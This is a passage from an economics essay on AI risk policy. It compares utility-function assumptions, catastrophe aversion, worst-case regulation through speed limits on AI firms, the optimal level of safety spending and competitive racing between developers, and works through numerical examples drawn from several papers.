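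Data on interest rates and savings cannot show which form is right, since both forms fit them equally well. Choices between certain gambles could distinguish them. Suppose someone must choose between two coin flips that determine how their next two decades go. The first makes both decades good or both bad. The second makes one good and the other bad, with the order depending on the coin. A person who adds up discounted utility is indifferent between the two flips, even if impatient. One who dislikes gambles over a whole life prefers the second. An experiment could measure that preference, but only for people's own lives. When the good and bad decades belong to different generations, nobody lives through both, and whether the planner should still want one to make up for the other is an ethical question. Bommier and colleagues do not claim that either form is better.

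### A tenth of the people or a tenth of a chance

Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. In both cases, each person has a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that a model built on this feeling could imply more caution about AI.

Because of the equality, his planner, when not discounting, would accept a 50% extinction risk to double everyone's lifespan. Gambling to double life-years is the same as gambling to double total welfare, so a planner with k = 1 would accept a 27% risk and one with k = 2 would accept 12%.

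The case for Jones's equality is that the alternative can go against everyone's wishes. Suppose a planner must choose between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of some share of the population, picked at random. The planner with k = 1 would rather let 16% of people die than run the 10% risk, and the planner with k = 2 would let 25% die. Each person's chance of death would rise from 10% to 16% or 25%, and if people cared only about surviving, they would all object. Bommier and colleagues accept that such a planner may sacrifice people's expected welfare to make the total less risky.

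Some economists have even argued that it can be better for deaths to come together. Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all four die, and otherwise everyone survives. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought the family should fly together. Marc Fleurbaey has defended a similar attitude in public policy, arguing that a shared fate avoids inequality between those who die and those who live.

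The President and Vice President of the United States, on the other hand, do not travel together. Suppose each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing. Flying apart nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies, but it cuts the chance of losing both from one in a thousand to one in a million. This is worth doing because either can take over the other's work. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses both examples to show that people may reasonably want to avoid joint deaths in one situation and prefer them in another.

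Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths when the expected number is the same. Of the 19 survey results they list, 13 show people preferring the more spread-out distribution, three show aversion and three are mixed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that at least 70% of people chose a gamble over certain deaths, even as he varied both the number of deaths and the odds.

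Wording strongly affects answers to these surveys. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 400 people dying, 78% chose the gamble. When the same outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 28% did.

The surveys also provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction. Most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, the choices are hypothetical, and respondents rarely have to think like a government. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he thinks the larger disaster deserves priority because losing most of a country would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. He also worries that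 people would give it lower priority because they tend to neglect remote dangers. If so, a survey that finds no aversion to catastrophe may reflect that neglect rather than a considered view.

Parfit's point about survivors means a planner can regard extinction as much worse than scattered deaths without being risk-averse. Suppose 10% of people die and the population then returns to its old path at 1% a year, which takes about ten and a half years. If the planner counts future people and uses a total discount rate of 2%, the disaster reduces total future welfare by 1%. A 10% chance of extinction reduces expected future welfare by 10%, so it is ten times as bad even though the planner only adds welfare. Jones's equality therefore holds only if the population never recovers or the planner counts only people now alive.

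This seems a better reason for caution about AI than catastrophe aversion, because it doesn't require anyone to accept a higher chance of dying in exchange for a less variable total. But it also brings back the question of whose future counts, which surveys cannot settle.

### Harm that takes a share and harm that subtracts

How much a society should spend on safety as it grows richer depends on how harm enters the utility function. A few lines of algebra are enough to show why, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, the share worth giving up to avoid extinction rises with wealth, but the share worth giving up to avoid a proportional loss does not.

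Suppose γ is 2, so utility is a constant minus 1/c. People can give up a share s of their consumption to remove a 10% chance of disaster.

1. If the disaster halves consumption, the most they should give up satisfies 1/((1 − s)c) = 0.9 × 1/c + 0.1 × 2/c. Every term contains 1/c, so consumption cancels out. What remains is 1/(1 − s) = 1.1, and s is 9% for rich and poor alike.
2. If the disaster instead subtracts a fixed amount H from utility, the condition is 1/((1 − s)c) = 1/c + 0.1 × H. Multiplying by c gives 1/(1 − s) = 1 + 0.1 × H × c. Consumption does not cancel, and s rises with it.
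3. Death subtracts all of a person's utility, 7 − 1/c with the usual inputs. That amount hardly changes as people get richer, so death behaves like a subtracted harm.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Halving of consumption | Harm that subtracts 1 unit of utility | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 38% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% | 57% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 87% |

Halving today's consumption lowers utility by exactly one unit, so the first two kinds of harm are equally bad at the start. They differ only once consumption grows, because an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, while the subtracted harm stays as bad as it was. If γ is above 1, the share of consumption that people should pay to avoid a subtracted harm therefore rises as they get richer. With log utility, halving consumption always lowers utility by the same 0.69 units, so the two forms are identical. If γ is below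 1, the share falls as people get richer.

Climate economists usually assume that warming destroys a share of output. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, argued that for extreme warming it may make "just as much sense" to subtract from welfare a loss that grows with the square of the temperature change. Suppose γ is 2 and some amount of warming is as bad as losing 2.1% of consumption at today's incomes. For people ten times richer, the same warming is as bad as losing 2.1% of consumption if harm is proportional, but 18% if it is subtracted from welfare. No study of today's losses could distinguish the two assumptions, because they agree at today's incomes.

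Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, tested a closely related change in DICE. They split consumption into ordinary goods and environmental goods, such as clean water and wild species, which growth does not increase. They assumed that people get 10% of their utility from environmental goods today. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of good can replace the other, at 0.5. At that value, if the price of environmental goods rises by 1% relative to ordinary goods, people buy only 0.5% less of them relative to ordinary goods.

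With γ = 2 and this elasticity, their utility function simplifies to

u = −0.9/C − 0.1/E

where C is ordinary consumption and E is environmental goods. They assume that warming of T degrees divides E by 1 + aT², where a is a constant. The second term then subtracts a loss that grows with the square of the temperature, which is the form Weitzman proposed. Under this formula, people should give up 10% of their ordinary consumption to prevent a halving of E today, and 53% once they are ten times richer.

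Sterner and Persson ran the model with the same estimate of today's damage in each case, a loss of about 2% of output at 2.5°C.

| Form of the harm | Time preference | Carbon dioxide in 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods fully replace what is lost | 3% at first, then falling | Over 600 parts per million | Eventually over 3.5°C |
| Environmental goods are hard to replace | 3% at first, then falling | About 450 | Slightly over 2°C |
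| Ordinary goods fully replace what is lost | 0.1% | Just under 450 | Almost entirely below 2°C |

Changing the form did about as much as cutting time preference, the parameter that dominated the argument over Stern's review, from 3% to 0.1%. But the result depends on the elasticity, which Sterner and Persson admit is hard to estimate for such broad groups of goods. When they raised it from 0.5 to 1, the effect almost disappeared. When they kept it at 0.5 and doubled the environmental share of utility to 20%, carbon dioxide in 2100 fell to 400 parts per million. They expect a low value because the goods that are hardest to replace come to dominate as they grow scarcer. For example, agriculture is about a quarter of the world economy, so losing 1% of the harvest might cost 0.24% of output, but losing half of it would cost far more than 12%, since people would spend almost anything on food.

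For AI, the choice between adding and multiplying matters most for harms that leave people alive and rich. Suppose that losing control over the future to AI systems is as bad, at today's incomes, as losing half of one's consumption. Suppose also that AI would make everybody 55 times richer but that people would certainly lose control. With γ = 2, utility today is 6. If the harm is proportional, people end up as well off as if they had 27.5 times today's consumption, utility is 6.96, and the planner should accept. If the harm instead subtracts one unit of utility, the amount lost by halving consumption today, utility is 5.98, and the planner should refuse. More growth would not change that answer, because with γ = 2 even unlimited growth adds less than one unit to today's utility. With log utility, the planner accepts in both cases.

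People's choices can help more here than with gambles over the fate of humanity, because the question is how people value one thing against another in their own lives. For a small risk, the amount people will pay to avoid a proportional harm rises by 1% for each 1% rise in consumption, while the amount they will pay to avoid a subtracted harm rises by γ%. A person who consumes twice the average should pay twice as much in the first case and, if γ is 2, four times as much in the second. Studies of the value of life measure this percentage rise for the risk of death, but their estimates range from well below 1 to about 3. For environmental goods, economists can ask what people at different incomes would pay for clean water or the survival of a species. For control over the future, surveys would have to compare the shares of income that rich and poor people would give up to keep it.

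## Deciding when the right form is unknown

Surveys and wage studies may eventually narrow the choice among these forms, but governments and companies are making decisions about AI now. Log utility and γ = 2 both match the price that Americans put on small risks of death, yet they lead to very different recommendations. A planner who cannot tell which is right might average over them, prepare for the worst case, or look for a policy that works well under both.

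### Averaging over utility functions

Suppose the planner thinks log utility and γ = 2 are equally likely to be right. In the gamble that multiplies everyone's consumption by 55, success adds 4 units of utility with log utility and 0.98 with γ = 2, for an average gain of 2.49. Extinction loses 6 units in both cases. The break-even risk is therefore 2.49/(2.49 + 6), or 29%.

The average makes sense because a unit of utility is worth the same amount of today's consumption in both functions.

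The table applies different weights to the 55-fold gamble and to Jones's gambles on 10% growth and on a singularity.

| Weight on log utility (the rest on γ = 2) | 55-fold gain | 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 14% | 5.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 29% | 24% | 100% |
| 100% | 40% | 36% | 100% |

A small weight on log utility has a small effect for the two finite gains. But a singularity gives an infinite gain under log utility, so any positive weight on log utility makes the expected gain infinite. A planner who is 99% sure that utility has a ceiling should then act exactly like one who is sure that it has none.

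Faster growth can cause the same problem without a singularity. At a total discount rate of 2%, growth of 10% makes welfare infinite if γ is 0.8 or less, and the evidence on people's choices does not rule out such values. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, a planner with γ = 0.7 and a 3% discount rate accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty if AI growth is 10% or more. At a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without AI, so the paper cannot compare the two options.

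Infinite losses are possible too, since Weitzman's dismal theorem applies to any utility function without a floor. A planner who gives some weight to a function with no ceiling and some to one with no floor may face both an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and their average is undefined.

One remedy is to put a ceiling on every utility function, though no data can show which ceiling is right. With equal weights, the break-even risk for a singularity is 12% if log utility stops rising at ten times today's consumption, 32% if it stops at a thousand times, and 50% if it stops at a million times.

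An economist can instead rescale the utility functions so that each gives extinction a score of 0 and the best available outcome a score of 1. The break-even risk is then the weighted average of the functions' separate break-even risks. For a singularity, putting a 1% weight on log utility raises the break-even risk only from 7.1% to 8.1%. But rescaling gives up the shared scale, and it makes the answer depend on which options are available. With equal weights, the break-even risk for the 55-fold gamble is 27% if no other gamble is available. If a singularity is also available, the best outcome under log utility is infinite, so rescaling reduces the 55-fold gain to zero. Only the γ = 2 function then affects the answer, and the break-even risk for the 55-fold gamble falls to 14%.

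A simpler method is to discard the most extreme functions. With γ values of 1, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3, this means dropping the functions with the highest and lowest break-even risks and weighting the other three equally, which gives a break-even risk of 35% for a singularity. If the list had also included γ = 0.9, the same rule would have dropped 0.9 instead of 1, and the break-even risk would have been 100%. Another problem is that the rule drops log utility (γ = 1) because so much is at stake if it is right, which is not evidence that it is wrong.

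Averaging over utility functions is therefore reasonable for gains of a known, finite size. For a singularity, each remedy replaces the choice of utility function with another choice that is just as hard to justify.

### Guarding against the worst case

A planner who does not want to assign weights can choose the option whose worst result is least bad. When the utility function is uncertain, this means following the most cautious candidate. If the candidates are log utility and γ = 2, the planner should accept a 14% risk for the 55-fold gain. For a singularity, adding γ = 10 would cut the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 0.2%, so a single extreme candidate can decide the answer under this rule too.

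Another rule is to minimize the largest regret, meaning the welfare lost by choosing wrongly. With the same two functions, this gives 29% for the 55-fold gain, the same as averaging with equal weights. For a singularity it gives 100%, because refusing would cause infinite regret if log utility were right.

Worst-case reasoning works better when the uncertainty is about what a company knows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who oversees one AI firm. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither side knows which. The firm can scale it up but not back down. Both sides learn as use expands and time passes, but the firm may learn more. The firm may also care too little about harm or gain too much from success.

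The regulator wants a policy that does as well as possible in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however skewed its incentives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, and caps the firm at that speed. The firm can go slower without penalty, and the cap changes as the regulator learns more.

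A one-period example with invented numbers shows why this works. The technology has an 80% chance of being good. Using it is worth 10 to society if it is good and −30 if it is bad. The firm bears only a third of the harm, so its own payoffs are 10 and −10.

1. With no further information, society expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, so the regulator allows use.
2. The firm may know no more than the regulator does. In that case no policy can earn society more than 2, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.
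3. If the firm does know more, it holds back only when it thinks the chance that the technology is good is below 50%. Society would want it to hold back at anything below 75%, so the firm's restraint always helps society.
4. Suppose a private test has a 20% chance of lowering the firm's estimate to 40% and otherwise raises it to 90%. The firm holds back after the bad result, and society's expected payoff rises from 2 to 4.8.
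5. A tax on use could make things worse. A firm with no private information expects to gain 6, so a tax of 7 would stop it, and society would lose its expected 2.

Over many periods, the regulator also has to consider that going slowly now keeps open the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

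Their result removes one disagreement from the earlier sections. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that information arrives with time, while Gans assumed that it arrives through use. The speed limit works whether the firm learns from time, use, or any mixture of the two. It also works if a bad technology can become good while society waits, for example because researchers find ways to make it safe.

But the regulator must still know its own starting beliefs and how much society would gain or lose. If society's loss from the bad outcome in the example were 50 instead of 30, the expected payoff would be −2 and the regulator should forbid use. The theorem doesn't determine which loss is right, and the size of such a loss can differ between log utility and γ = 2. In Jones's first model, with a 1% hazard rate, the best length of use is 40 years with log utility and 4.5 years with γ = 2, so regulators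 with different utility functions would set very different caps.

The proof also assumes that the firm is no more cautious than society. A firm that feared lawsuits might hold back a technology that society would want, and a speed limit would not encourage the firm to release it. Gan's guarantees about pauses are similarly limited, since they allow for unknown research productivity but assume a particular hazard function.

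### Spending on safety

How much to spend on reducing the risk may depend less on the form of the model. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much of its income society should spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. In this calculation, he counts only people alive today and ignores any gains from AI.

In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies in ten years' time if society spends nothing. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

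A short calculation shows when it is worth spending anything at all. An average American's remaining life, ten years from now, is worth about 120 years of today's consumption. Removing a 0.5% risk to it is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income. Society should spend something if, roughly,

share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × value of removing that risk

is greater than 1. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3.

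Curvature does not appear in this calculation, and it has little effect on the best amount to spend. With the value of life held at $10 million, Jones's equations give 18% of GDP with log utility, 15.8% with γ = 2 and 14% with γ = 3. But the break-even risk for 10% growth falls from 36% to 1.9% over the same range. Choosing how much to spend means weighing today's consumption against the value of life, which wage studies measure directly, while the break-even risk depends on how much people would enjoy incomes that nobody has yet had.

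The type of catastrophe matters more. At the value of life in this example, permanently halving consumption reduces welfare by 15% to 22% as much as extinction does. The product in the calculation then falls from 3 to less than 0.7, so the planner should spend nothing to prevent a 1% risk of such a loss.

The effectiveness of spending matters just as much. If a year's GDP removed less than about 15% of the removable risk, instead of 50%, the planner should again spend nothing. Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing each of these inputs at random from a range:

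| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 0–99% |
| Value of life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 5–20 |

The best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and nothing in 33%, with an average of 8.1%. Also counting one future generation as large as today's population raised the share of runs with at least 1% to 84%. Letting the risk range up to 10% instead raised it to 87%.

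These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose. They are not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile, because he had no data on how well it works and treated every level of effectiveness in the range as equally likely.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk, even if utility has no ceiling. They add that if nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

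Their case against development is much less robust than their case for safety. They use the utility function (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, so utility is zero at subsistence. Their published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. This makes a year of life extremely valuable when γ is above 1. The last column below shows their results recalculated with a year of life worth six years of consumption. Both risk columns use their 3% discount rate and assume annual growth of 1.75% without AI and 30% with it.

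| γ | Implied value of a life-year (years of consumption) | Acceptable extinction risk, as published | Acceptable risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | Any | Any |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

(The text of the paper gives the figure for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

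With γ = 2, the recalculation raises the acceptable risk several thousandfold. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Developing AI is therefore a close call on the recalculated figures but a clear mistake on the published ones.

A high willingness to pay also does not by itself justify high spending. It measures how much society would give up to eliminate the risk, but spending that much may not eliminate it. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world underinvests in AI safety therefore needs evidence that more spending would reduce the risk.

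A rule for individual projects avoids several of these problems. On Jones's figures, lowering the risk of extinction ten years from now by one in a million is worth about $7 to each American, or more than $2 billion across the country. The value is the same for any of the utility functions that match the same value of life, and counting future generations would only raise it. The rule still requires estimating how much a project would lower the risk, which is hard, but it doesn't require knowing whether utility has a ceiling.

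### When companies compete

Nearly all these models assume a single decision-maker who can carry out the best policy. Companies racing each other may choose a different policy, even if they understand the risks perfectly.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than AI improves at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

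Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety improves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three outcomes:

- If the hazard rate is below 5% a year, the firms race. Racing together instead of keeping pace with safety adds 5 percentage points to each firm's profit growth, which outweighs the risk.
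- Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or keep pace with safety. Both firms would be better off keeping pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above 10%, keeping pace is stable and constant racing is not. Slowing down costs a leading firm 10 points of profit growth but spares it a larger hazard, so it gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Jones's planner, by comparison, accepts a hazard of at most 1.67% a year in exchange for 10% growth. The two models measure gains differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap clearly arises because the firms count only their own lost profits, while the planner counts everyone's lives.

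Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with a 6% hazard rate and firms that discount profits at 15% a year, both can keep pace with safety only if the delay before a rival responds is shorter than about two years. At a 5.5% hazard rate, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

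Faster safety progress also helps. If safety improved at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, so firms would hold back at lower levels of danger. This strengthens the case for safety spending that benefits both firms. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety, a race remains possible even when safety improves at almost full speed.

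In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same total resources among more firms speeds up the industry as a whole and makes doom more likely once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect to lose by achieving it, so one cannot predict their behavior from the planner's break-even risk. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters.

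Competition also weakens the guarantee behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, which relies on a firm holding back when it privately learns of a danger. A firm with a rival may continue anyway, because the rival could cause the same harm even if the firm stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo covers several firms with different attitudes to risk but does not model competition between them.
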